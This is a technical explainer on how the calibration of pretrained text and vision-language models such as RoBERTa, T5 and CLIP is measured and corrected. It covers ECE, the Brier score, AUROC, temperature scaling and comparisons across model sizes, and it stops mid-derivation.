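# Calibration of pretrained language and vision-language models across architectures and sizes

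## Confidence, accuracy and how the gap between them is measured

Calibration is how closely the probability a model assigns to its answers matches the share of those answers that are correct. If an image classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the labels it assigns with 80% confidence are correct. A model can be calibrated without being accurate, for example if it is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence. A model that is right 80% of the time but always reports 99% confidence is fairly accurate but badly calibrated.

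The difference between confidence and accuracy matters when people use the reported probability to make decisions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. A hospital that sets the threshold at 90% has to trust that answers above it are right at least nine times in ten.

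Pretrained models learn from a huge collection of text or captioned images before being applied to a particular task. Well-known examples are RoBERTa and T5, which handle text, and CLIP, which matches images with text. Pretrained models differ in calibration error, and the larger version of a model is sometimes better calibrated than the smaller one and sometimes worse. Researchers have variously attributed these differences to capacity, long training, architecture, pretraining data and the training loss. Comparing these explanations requires careful measurement, because computing the error differently can reverse the trend they are meant to explain.

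### From scores to probabilities

A classifier with $K$ classes finishes its computation with $K$ numbers, one score per class. These scores, called logits, can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier answers with the first class. Its confidence is the largest of the probabilities, 0.84.

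The softmax formula guarantees only that its outputs are positive and add up to one. Doubling logits of 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 without changing the answer. The overall scale of the logits therefore has a large effect on confidence and none on accuracy, so an accurate model can still be poorly calibrated.

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

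Calibration describes groups of predictions, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't show whether a confidence of 0.8 was accurate. It also depends on the dataset as well as the model, since the probability of a correct answer is taken over the examples the model is given. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of 117,702 image-classification networks. The networks with the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, often did not have the lowest error on the related CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

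The definition covers only the top answer. A stricter version requires all $K$ probabilities to match their observed frequencies, including the 0.11 and the 0.04 above. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) uses the top-answer version as the weaker but more practical condition, and so does most work on pretrained models.

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

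Confidence is continuous, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, and accuracy cannot be computed at a single value such as 0.8137. Researchers usually sort predictions into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy, the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points for a calibrated model lie along the diagonal, while points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. The plot does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large dip may reflect only a handful of cases.

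Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the diagram into one number by averaging the distances from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $n_m$ the number in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions that fall into three bins:

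| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Weight | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.88 | +7 points | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.72 | +3 points | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −5 points | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The ECE is 4.2 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 5.6 percentage points. The signed gap is average confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set. Average confidence is 0.85 and the model gets 804 of the 1,000 right, so the signed gap is 4.6 points. The two figures differ because the model is underconfident on the 100 predictions in the last row. ECE adds that row's 0.5 points, while the signed gap subtracts them (4.2 + 0.9 − 0.5). ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap, and the two are equal when the model errs in the same direction in every bin. Unlike ECE, the signed gap shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident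 overall.

### What ECE leaves out

The same cancellation can happen inside a bin, where ECE cannot measure it, so coarse bins can hide error. Putting all 1,000 predictions above into a single bin from 0.5 to 1 lowers the ECE from 5.6 to 4.6, though the model has not changed.

Fine bins have the opposite fault and overstate the error. If a perfectly calibrated model makes only eight predictions in a bin, all at confidence 0.8, the expected number correct is 6.4, which a whole number can't match. The standard deviation of the bin's accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 8}$, or about 14 points. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions per run and the usual 15 equal-width bins,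 and the ECE was systematically large. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less bias. The researchers also compared estimators for choosing how to correct a miscalibrated network. The usual ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three of ten networks, and their own estimator did for seven.

The small-sample bias in expected calibration error (ECE) affects some models more than others. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for a family of image classifiers on 40,000 test images and found a nearly straight line, whose slope changed sign with the number of bins. With 15 bins of about 2,667 images each, the more accurate models had higher ECE. With 5,000 bins of eight images each, they had lower ECE, because the bias is larger for less accurate models. Since larger models are usually more accurate, a careless choice of bins can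 create a false trend with model size or hide a real one.

ECE depends most on the number of bins when a model is already close to calibrated. In the networks that Tao and colleagues measured, ECE always rose with the number of bins, but it rose most after a correction that removes most of the real error, doubling at 100 bins and quintupling at 500. A better estimator cannot fully solve the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, for the version of ECE with squared distances, no method reliably approaches the true value without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence.

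ECE is still useful despite these problems. Tao and colleagues found that it ranks networks much as most other calibration measures do, and *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) acknowledges its flaws but uses it because it remains the standard for comparison. It is reasonable to treat the difference between an ECE of 3 and an ECE of 9 as meaningful when both come from one paper that used the same bins and test set, but a difference between 3.1 in one paper and 3.8 in another may not reflect any difference in calibration.

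Even when ECE is estimated without error, a low value does not show that the confidences are useful. A predictor that gave the same answers as the model in the table but reported a confidence of 0.804 for every one would have an ECE of exactly zero, because all its predictions would fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy. The hospital above could not use that number to separate the cases that need a doctor from those that do not.

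### Brier score and AUROC

Two other measures catch that predictor. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

with $y_i = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Statisticians call it a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) contrasts it on this point with ECE, which anyone can push towards zero by predicting the overall accuracy.

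For a group of predictions with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the Brier score is $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. The first term is miscalibration, and the second is the uncertainty left inside the group, which shrinks when a model sorts its answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If every prediction sits at its bin's average, the model in the table scores 0.151. The constant predictor scores 0.158, so the Brier score ranks the two correctly, while ECE reverses them. Perfect calibration of the same three groups would only lower the model's score to 0.148. As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes, the Brier score usually stays above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

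It also shows how little of the score is about calibration here. Most of it follows accuracy, and a model can improve its Brier score greatly by getting more answers right while its confidences drift. Minderer and colleagues deal with this by first fitting a line that predicts the Brier score from the classification error, and then comparing what is left over. (Some papers add up the squared errors over all classes, which can take the score above 1, so figures from different papers may not be on one scale.)

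The Brier score can mislead too. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which tests language models in many languages, found that Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 41.9 points, but nearly its best Brier score outside English, 0.196. A model that is right 2% of the time and reports 0.44 confidence would produce roughly both figures. Each wrong answer at that confidence has a squared error of only about 0.19, less than the 0.25 for a model that reports 0.5 and is right half the time. The paper advises against interpreting calibration metrics where accuracy is at or below chance.

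AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidences. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model in the table scores 0.66, counting ties as half. The constant predictor has zero ECE but an AUROC of only 0.5, a combination that *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives as a reason to report both metrics. AUROC is also insufficient alone, because halving every confidence leaves it unchanged.

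### Temperature scaling

Because so much miscalibration comes from the scale of the logits, a very simple repair often works. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidences and a $T$ below 1 raises them. With the logits 3, 1 and 0 from earlier, confidence is 0.84 at $T=1$, 0.63 at $T=2$ and 0.98 at $T=0.5$. Changing $T$ does not change which logit is largest, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. Fitting $T$ leaves the model's weights fixed and uses labelled examples held out from training. The fitted value is the one that minimises the negative log-likelihood on those examples, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class.

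Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling to calibration research and were surprised by how well it worked. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Although it has only one parameter, it generally worked better on image tasks than corrections with many more.

A single temperature cannot correct every calibration error. If the model in the table faces a two-class task, the best-fitting temperature is about 1.43, which lowers the three confidences from 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 to 0.887, 0.683 and 0.535. The 600 most confident predictions are now nearly calibrated, but the 100 least confident, which were already underconfident, have become more so. ECE falls from 5.6 to 2.2 points. The remaining error is the part that raising or lowering confidence overall cannot correct. Minderer and colleagues argue that this remainder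 is often more informative than the error before scaling, because general over- or underconfidence can hide differences between model families and may result simply from how long a model was trained. Comparisons before and after scaling can favor different models, and both are legitimate.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

Pretraining uses data that nobody has labelled for a task, such as web text or images with their original captions. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Zero-shot classification skips fine-tuning and applies the pretrained model directly to the task. The source of a model's confidence depends on whether it is fine-tuned or used zero-shot.

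RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) is a text encoder, a network that turns text into vectors of numbers. It is a transformer, so in each of its layers every position in the text draws on a weighted mixture of the others. Pretraining picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, blanks out most of them, and trains the network to predict the originals, using 160 gigabytes of English text. To turn RoBERTa into a classifier, researchers add a small layer with one output per class and fine-tune the whole network. That layer does not exist during pretraining, so RoBERTa produces confidence scores for a task such as classifying film reviews only after it has been fine-tuned on that task. The large version has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers and about 125 million parameters, roughly 15 million more than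 its predecessor BERT-base because its vocabulary is larger.

T5 classifies without the extra layer. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) treats every task as turning input text into output text. An encoder reads the input, and a decoder writes the output token by token, with a softmax over the whole vocabulary at each step. Pretraining removes short stretches of text from a 750-gigabyte web corpus and trains the model to supply them, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes. For classification, the model writes the label as a word, such as "entailment" when asked whether one sentence follows from another, and its confidence is the probability of that word. Some probability may go to words that are not labels. A researcher must either leave it there or rescale the label probabilities to sum to one,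 which raises the reported confidence. T5-base has about 220 million parameters, T5-large about 770 million, and the largest version 11 billion.

CLIP links pictures to words. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images with their captions. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and rewards high similarity between each image and its own caption, and low similarity with all the others. To classify an image zero-shot, one writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and computes

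$$p_k = \frac{e^{s\,\cos(v,\,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{s\,\cos(v,\,t_j)}}$$

where $v$ is the image's vector, $t_k$ the vector of the text for class $k$, and $\cos$ their cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1.

The multiplier $s$ is one divided by a temperature, and CLIP learns it in pretraining along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 and capped it at 100. If an image has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 with three class texts, the confidence in the first class is 0.50 at $s=14$ and 0.95 at $s=100$. Zero-shot confidence therefore depends heavily on a value that CLIP learned by matching images with captions, before it was applied to the classes in question.

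CLIP's transformer versions are named after their image encoders: ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 (B for base) and ViT-L/14 (L for large). The number is the width in pixels of the patches into which the encoder cuts the image. A transformer layer of width $d$ has roughly $12d^2$ parameters. The depths and widths that Radford and colleagues list give about 150 million parameters for the base-size models and about 425 million for ViT-L/14, including the text encoder.

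Generative language models predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Like T5, they compute a softmax over the vocabulary at every step, and the probability of the token that carries the answer, such as the letter in a multiple-choice question, can serve as confidence. One can also sample several answers and measure how often they agree, or prompt the model to state its confidence. After pretraining, developers usually turn these models into assistants through post-training, which uses example instructions, human preferences or reinforcement learning (training by reward).

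The word "base" has two meanings in research on pretrained models. Papers on generative models call a model of any size a "base model" if it has had only pretraining. In "RoBERTa-base", the word refers to size, and the model keeps the name after fine-tuning. Clearer terms are "pretrained-only" for a language model without post-training and "base-size" for the smaller published version of a model like RoBERTa. The distinction matters for calibration because comparing a base-size model with a large one tests the effect of size, while comparing a pretrained-only model with its assistant version tests the effect of post-training.

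## What base-size and large versions of T5, RoBERTa and CLIP score

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, by Adrien Le Coz, Stéphane Herbin and Faouzi Adjed, tests methods for correcting confidence. As a baseline, it measures the uncorrected calibration of two sizes of T5, two sizes of RoBERTa and three versions of CLIP with one procedure. Before correction, the larger T5 is worse calibrated than the smaller one on all four text datasets, while the larger RoBERTa is usually better calibrated than the smaller one on the same datasets.

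### Datasets, splits and fine-tuned models

The study uses four text datasets and four image datasets:

| Dataset | What the model has to classify | Classes | Examples for recalibration | Examples for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fine Foods | Food reviews, as bad, neutral or good | 3 | 78,741 | 91,606 |
| DynaSent | Sentences, as negative, neutral or positive | 3 | 11,160 | 4,320 |
| MNLI | Sentence pairs, as entailment, neutral or contradiction | 3 | 19,635 | 9,815 |
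| Yahoo Answers | Questions with answers, by topic | 10 | 14,000 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 10 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 1,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| ImageNet-21K | Photographs | 10,450 | 261,250 | 261,250 |

For each dataset, the researchers pooled examples held back from training and randomly split them into one part for fitting corrections and another for testing. They did this five times and averaged the results. They did not test CLIP on ImageNet-21K, where they tested only two supervised networks (networks trained on labelled images).

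The pretrained T5 and RoBERTa weights come from the public model library Transformers. For fine-tuning, the study's appendix refers to *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), whose code the researchers also used, so the recipe is Chen and colleagues'. It is less clear whether Le Coz and colleagues reran the fine-tuning or used models that were already fine-tuned.

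In the prompt-based recipe, a template adds a phrase with a gap to the input, and the model fills the gap with a word that stands for one of the classes. RoBERTa learned to fill gaps during pretraining, so it does not need the new output layer that researchers usually add for classification. Its confidence comes from comparing the scores of the class words.

### T5 gets worse with size and RoBERTa mostly gets better

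Before any correction, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the fine-tuned models, in percentage points, is:

| Dataset | T5-base | T5-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fine Foods | 5.18 | 5.76 | 7.90 | 6.83 |
| DynaSent | 7.99 | 9.73 | 17.37 | 14.88 |
| MNLI | 6.48 | 7.59 | 10.26 | 8.18 |
| Yahoo Answers | 6.64 | 9.04 | 19.53 | 19.65 |

T5-large's error is 0.6 to 2.4 points higher than T5-base's on all four datasets. RoBERTa-large's error is 1.1 to 2.5 points lower than RoBERTa-base's on three of them and almost the same on Yahoo Answers.

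All sixteen models are overconfident. The next table gives average confidence followed by accuracy, both in percent:

| Dataset | T5-base | T5-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fine Foods | 95.0 / 89.8 | 97.3 / 91.6 | 97.8 / 90.0 | 98.2 / 91.4 |
| DynaSent | 86.8 / 78.8 | 91.8 / 82.2 | 95.1 / 77.7 | 96.0 / 81.2 |
| MNLI | 94.8 / 88.4 | 97.6 / 90.1 | 96.7 / 86.4 | 97.1 / 88.9 |
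| Yahoo Answers | 82.0 / 75.3 | 84.6 / 75.6 | 91.9 / 72.4 | 92.5 / 72.8 |

The difference between confidence and accuracy almost exactly equals the ECE in every case, which means that these models are overconfident at nearly every level of confidence. For RoBERTa-base on DynaSent, for example, confidence exceeds accuracy by 17.4 points, and the ECE is 17.37.

Size has opposite effects in the two families, at least arithmetically, because confidence rises more than accuracy in T5 but less than accuracy in RoBERTa. From base-size to large, average accuracy rises by about the same amount in both, 1.8 points for T5 and 2.0 for RoBERTa, while average confidence rises by 3.2 points for T5 and only 0.6 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa-base had little room to become more confident, since its average confidence was already 95% or more on three of the datasets (fine-tuning can keep raising confidence after accuracy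 has levelled off). On Yahoo Answers, RoBERTa-large is hardly more accurate than RoBERTa-base, and its error is no smaller.

The same reversal appears in AUROC. It falls from T5-base to T5-large on all four datasets, most clearly on Amazon Fine Foods (0.850 to 0.813) and MNLI (0.844 to 0.820). It rises from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large on all four, with the largest gain on Amazon Fine Foods (0.835 to 0.879). Some of the other changes are only 0.005. AUROC does not depend on the overall level of confidence, so T5-large's higher average confidence cannot be the whole difference between it and T5-base. T5-large is also slightly worse at giving its errors lower confidence than its correct answers.

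T5-large has a better Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, than T5-base on three of the four datasets. On DynaSent, the score improves from 0.147 to 0.137. It gets worse only on Yahoo Answers, from 0.147 to 0.152, where accuracy barely changes. Someone who wants the best probabilities overall might well choose T5-large, despite its higher calibration error.

### How firm the size differences are

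Across the five random splits, the standard deviation of T5-base's ECE is 0.04 points on Yahoo Answers and 0.5 points on DynaSent, which has the smallest test set. Most differences between model sizes are much larger than this variation. However, the two RoBERTa models differ by only 0.12 points on Yahoo Answers, where RoBERTa-base alone varies by 0.09 points, so that result is best treated as a tie.

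This spread measures only the variation from which examples land in the test set, because the same fine-tuned weights produce the predictions in all five splits. Fine-tuning T5-large again with another random seed would give different weights and a different ECE, and the five splits don't show how much the ECE would change. With one fine-tuned model per size and dataset, a difference of 0.58 points on Amazon Fine Foods could be due to chance variation between training runs.

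The agreement across datasets is weak evidence that size has an effect. If size had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, all four T5 comparisons would go in the same direction one time in eight, which is too often to rule out chance. The AUROC results make chance a less likely explanation. Repeating the fine-tuning five times per model would have been much more informative than repeating the split.

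### Family differences against size differences

RoBERTa's error is higher than T5's at both sizes on all four datasets. The base versions differ by 2.7 points on Amazon Fine Foods, 9.4 on DynaSent, 3.8 on MNLI and 12.9 on Yahoo Answers. The large versions differ by 1.1, 5.2, 0.6 and 10.6 points, in the same order. The difference between families averages 5.8 points. The absolute difference between sizes within a family averages about 1.4 points, a quarter as much.

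That ratio depends a good deal on DynaSent and Yahoo Answers. On MNLI, the two large models are closer to each other (7.59 and 8.18) than either is to its base-size version. The dataset matters at least as much as the model family. RoBERTa-base scores 7.90 on Amazon Fine Foods and 19.53 on Yahoo Answers.

Accuracy explains little of the difference in calibration between families. On Amazon Fine Foods, the accuracies of T5-base and RoBERTa-base are within 0.2 points of each other, but RoBERTa-base is 2.8 points more confident. On Yahoo Answers, RoBERTa-base is 3 points less accurate and 10 points more confident. The comparison cannot show which feature of RoBERTa is responsible, because the families differ in size, architecture and pretraining text.

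*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* also tests two generative models that classify text without fine-tuning, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama-2 (13 billion), with zero, one, four or eight solved examples in the prompt. On SST-5, which grades the sentiment of sentences on five levels, Llama-2's ECE is 17.6 points with no examples, 29.4 with one, 37.6 with four and 7.0 with eight. The weights are the same throughout, so the 30-point range is due to the prompt alone. Llama-2 has a lower ECE than GPT-J in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and prompt. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models come from different developers and each test set has only 300 examples, which is small enough for ECE's small-sample bias to matter.

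### CLIP beside supervised image classifiers

This study uses CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, with OpenAI's published weights. Each cell below gives the ECE, with the signed gap in brackets (negative for underconfidence).

| CLIP version | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.5 (0.0) | 4.8 (−4.8) | 9.5 (−9.5) |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.8 (−0.3) | 5.4 (−5.4) | 10.6 (−10.6) |
| ViT-L/14 | 2.6 (+2.0) | 4.9 (−4.9) | 11.0 (−11.0) |

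ViT-L/14, the largest of the three CLIP models, has the highest calibration error on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but for opposite reasons. On ImageNet, where the three errors are 1.50, 1.80 and 2.57, it gains 12.8 points of accuracy over ViT-B/32 and 14.8 points of confidence, which makes it slightly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, it gains 13.6 points of accuracy but only 12.2 of confidence, so it becomes more underconfident. On CIFAR-10, there is no trend with model size.

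The CLIP versions differ in patch size as well as parameter count. ViT-L/14 cuts images into smaller patches than either base-size model. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have about the same number of parameters but different patch widths, and their errors differ by 0.3 points on ImageNet and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. The 1.1-point difference is most of the gap between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 on CIFAR-100.

The supervised classifiers below come from torchvision, another public library. ViT is the vision transformer, which the CLIP image encoders above also use. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which build an image's features from small neighbouring regions.

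| Supervised model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9 | 69.6 | 6.37 |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.0 | 74.2 | 4.27 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.0 | 75.5 | 5.61 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 5.17 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.0 | 65.3 | 18.77 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.4 | 71.9 | 12.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8 | 39.7 | 41.15 |

All of these are underconfident, contrary to the common belief that modern networks are overconfident. ResNet-50 is right four times out of five, but its average confidence is 40%. The supervised transformers allow a cleaner test of size than CLIP does, because ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/32 share a patch width, as do ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. In both pairs the larger model has the lower error. ViT-L/16's average confidence is within a point of its accuracy, but its ECE is 5.17, so it must be overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, and the two largely cancel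 in the average.

The average ECE on ImageNet is 2.0 points for CLIP, 4.4 for ViT, 15.3 for ResNet and 16.5 for ConvNeXt. Le Coz and colleagues suggest that CLIP's ECE may be lower because of its training on images with text, its zero-shot use or its very large training set. However, the largest supervised transformer, ViT-H/14, has an ECE of about 0.6, lower than all three CLIP versions. On the two CIFAR datasets, convolutional networks trained on those datasets average 1.8 and 6.0, compared with 5.0 and 10.4 for CLIP.

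ECE also varies widely within families. Among the ResNets, it is 2.71 for ResNet-18, 41.15 for ResNet-50 and 13.56 for ResNet-101, so it does not simply rise or fall with depth. Elsewhere in the same study, in a comparison that follows another paper's set-up (apparently also on ImageNet), a ResNet-50 has an ECE of 8.59. Binning cannot explain the difference, because ECE is never smaller than the signed gap, and the torchvision model's signed gap is 41 points. The two ResNet-50s must have been trained differently. Their ECEs differ by more than 30 points, which is more than the difference between any two family averages, so a single published model is weak evidence about its architecture.

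### What temperature scaling leaves behind

Temperature scaling works very unevenly on the text models. The ECE afterwards is:

| Dataset | T5-base | T5-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fine Foods | 1.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 | 2.52 |
| DynaSent | 1.18 | 3.20 | 13.20 | 10.94 |
| MNLI | 1.17 | 4.46 | 6.52 | 4.93 |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.67 | 1.47 | 12.02 | 12.77 |

On Yahoo Answers, both T5 models have a calibration error near 1 point after temperature scaling, while both RoBERTa models still have an error of 12 points or more. This may be because RoBERTa's confidences need different corrections at different levels, or because the fitting procedure never found the right temperature.

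Le Coz and colleagues' version of histogram binning lowers the average calibration error on Yahoo Answers to 0.69 points for T5 and 0.58 for RoBERTa. Histogram binning sorts the recalibration examples into ten groups by confidence and replaces each group's confidence with its share of correct answers. The usual version does this separately for every class and leaves errors of 3 to 4 points, while theirs does it once, based on whether the model's answer is correct. Their result does not decide between the two explanations, because histogram binning can correct miscalibration of any shape.

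After temperature scaling, RoBERTa-base still has an average confidence of 84.4% on Yahoo Answers, while its accuracy is 72.4%. This signed gap of 12.0 points equals the entire remaining ECE, so the model is still overconfident in practically every bin. A higher temperature would lower all its confidences, and some temperature would bring the average down to 72.4%. T5-base's remaining error on the same dataset is a problem of shape, with overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others. Its average confidence after scaling is within 0.3 points of its accuracy.

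It is still possible that the fit reached its goal and that the goal was wrong, since temperature scaling minimises a loss and not the ECE. A second fit in the study makes this unlikely. The researchers also fitted the temperature with a loss that asks only whether the answer is correct, and derived how that loss changes with $T$ for a single example:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial T} = \frac{1}{T^2}\cdot\frac{y-s}{1-s}\cdot\Bigl(z_{\max}-\sum_k z_k p_k\Bigr)$$

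Here $s$ is the confidence, $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $z_k$ are the scores and $p_k$ the probabilities after scaling. The last bracket is the highest score minus a weighted average of all the scores, so it is never negative. At the best temperature the slopes must average zero over the examples. But if accuracy is below confidence at every level, $y-s$ is negative on average at every level, and so is the slope. Raising $T$ would then reduce the loss further. This fit also ended with an average confidence of 84.4% and an ECE of 12.00, so it had very probably not reached its minimum. (The argument is not quite a proof, because each bin mixes examples with different scores.)

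The results for vector scaling also suggest an incomplete fit. This method fits a separate multiplier for each class and is the same as temperature scaling when the multipliers are equal, so a complete fit should do about as well or better. Yet it leaves RoBERTa-base with an error of 16.3 points on Yahoo Answers. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation with ten classes and 14,000 examples. Adding a penalty on extreme multipliers and using the correct-or-not loss reduced the error to 2.3 points. The most likely explanation for RoBERTa's 12 points is therefore that the search stopped too early, which most affected the models that needed the largest correction.

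After scaling, T5-large has a calibration error of 4.46 on MNLI, compared with 1.17 for T5-base. Much of that difference may also come from an incomplete fit, because T5-large is still overconfident by 4.4 points on average. The uncorrected scores are therefore the safer basis for comparing these text models.

On ImageNet, temperature scaling mostly errs by raising the confidence of underconfident networks too far. ViT-L/32's confidence goes from 74.2% to 81.6%, against an accuracy of 77.0%, and its ECE rises from 4.27 to 5.00. The researchers attribute this to the usual loss, which rewards probability on the true class and lowers confidence in a wrong answer only indirectly. With the correct-or-not loss, the ECE is 3.89. Even so, ordinary temperature scaling removes most of the difference between families. ResNet's average ECE falls from 15.3 points to 2.7 and ConvNeXt's from 16.5 to 3.7,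 while ViT's only falls from 4.4 to 4.1, leaving it with the highest of the three. CLIP's stays at 1.9 because its average confidence on ImageNet was already close to its accuracy.

Histogram binning gives the lowest calibration errors almost everywhere, but it makes models worse at ranking their answers by confidence, which ECE does not measure. With ten groups, a model can output at most ten different confidence values, so many answers that it used to rank now tie. On Yahoo Answers, RoBERTa-base's AUROC drops from 0.786 to 0.679, while T5-base's drops only from 0.816 to 0.800. Le Coz and colleagues therefore recommend histogram binning for the probabilities themselves, and a method with continuous output, such as temperature scaling, for deciding which answers to pass to a person.

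## The view that capacity and long training cause overconfidence

One explanation for T5-large's higher calibration error is that a large network can keep lowering its training loss long after it has learned the task. Once it classifies the training examples correctly, further training adds little accuracy but keeps raising its confidence. A network with more capacity to fit its training data reaches that stage sooner, and its confidence rises further. The argument dates from 2017 and was originally about image classifiers. It describes well what happens to RoBERTa, T5 and newer language models during fine-tuning, but it only partly explains the differences between model sizes.

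### The 2017 experiments on image networks

Guo and colleagues first compared two networks on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy and an ECE of 4.85 points. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy and its ECE was 16.53 points.

These networks differ in almost every respect, so the researchers then varied one property at a time. They trained ResNets of increasing depth, with 64 filters (learned pattern detectors) per layer, and 14-layer ResNets with increasing numbers of filters. ECE grew substantially with both depth and width, though even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

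Weight decay and batch normalization also affected calibration. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights more heavily, kept improving the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network and makes it easier to train, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated.

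The most informative experiment followed one network, a 110-layer ResNet, through training on CIFAR-100. The researchers cut its learning rate tenfold after 250 epochs (passes through the training set), and test error and test loss both dropped immediately. Test loss then rose during the rest of training because the network's probabilities got worse, even though its answers improved and test error fell further, from 29% to 27%. This differs from the usual form of overfitting, in which a network's answers on new data also get worse as it fits its training data more closely.

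Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality, and the depth and width results come from one architecture on one dataset. Depth alone does not determine calibration error. A 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 5.48 on ImageNet, while another 152-layer version had an ECE of 0.44 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The second ECE is low because that network was wrong on only 1.98% of the images. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the error rate.

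### Why the loss keeps rewarding confidence

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, also called the cross-entropy loss. If the network already classifies an example correctly, the true class is its top class, and the probability of that class is its confidence:

$$\ell = -\log p_{\text{true}} = -\log(\text{confidence})$$

Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its training loss is the average of −log(confidence), which can fall only if confidence rises on some examples. The loss reaches zero only at a confidence of exactly 1, which the softmax never gives for finite logits, so higher confidence still lowers the loss however long training has lasted.

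The simplest way to raise all the confidences is to multiply the logits by a number $s$ greater than 1. If $y$ is the true class, the loss becomes

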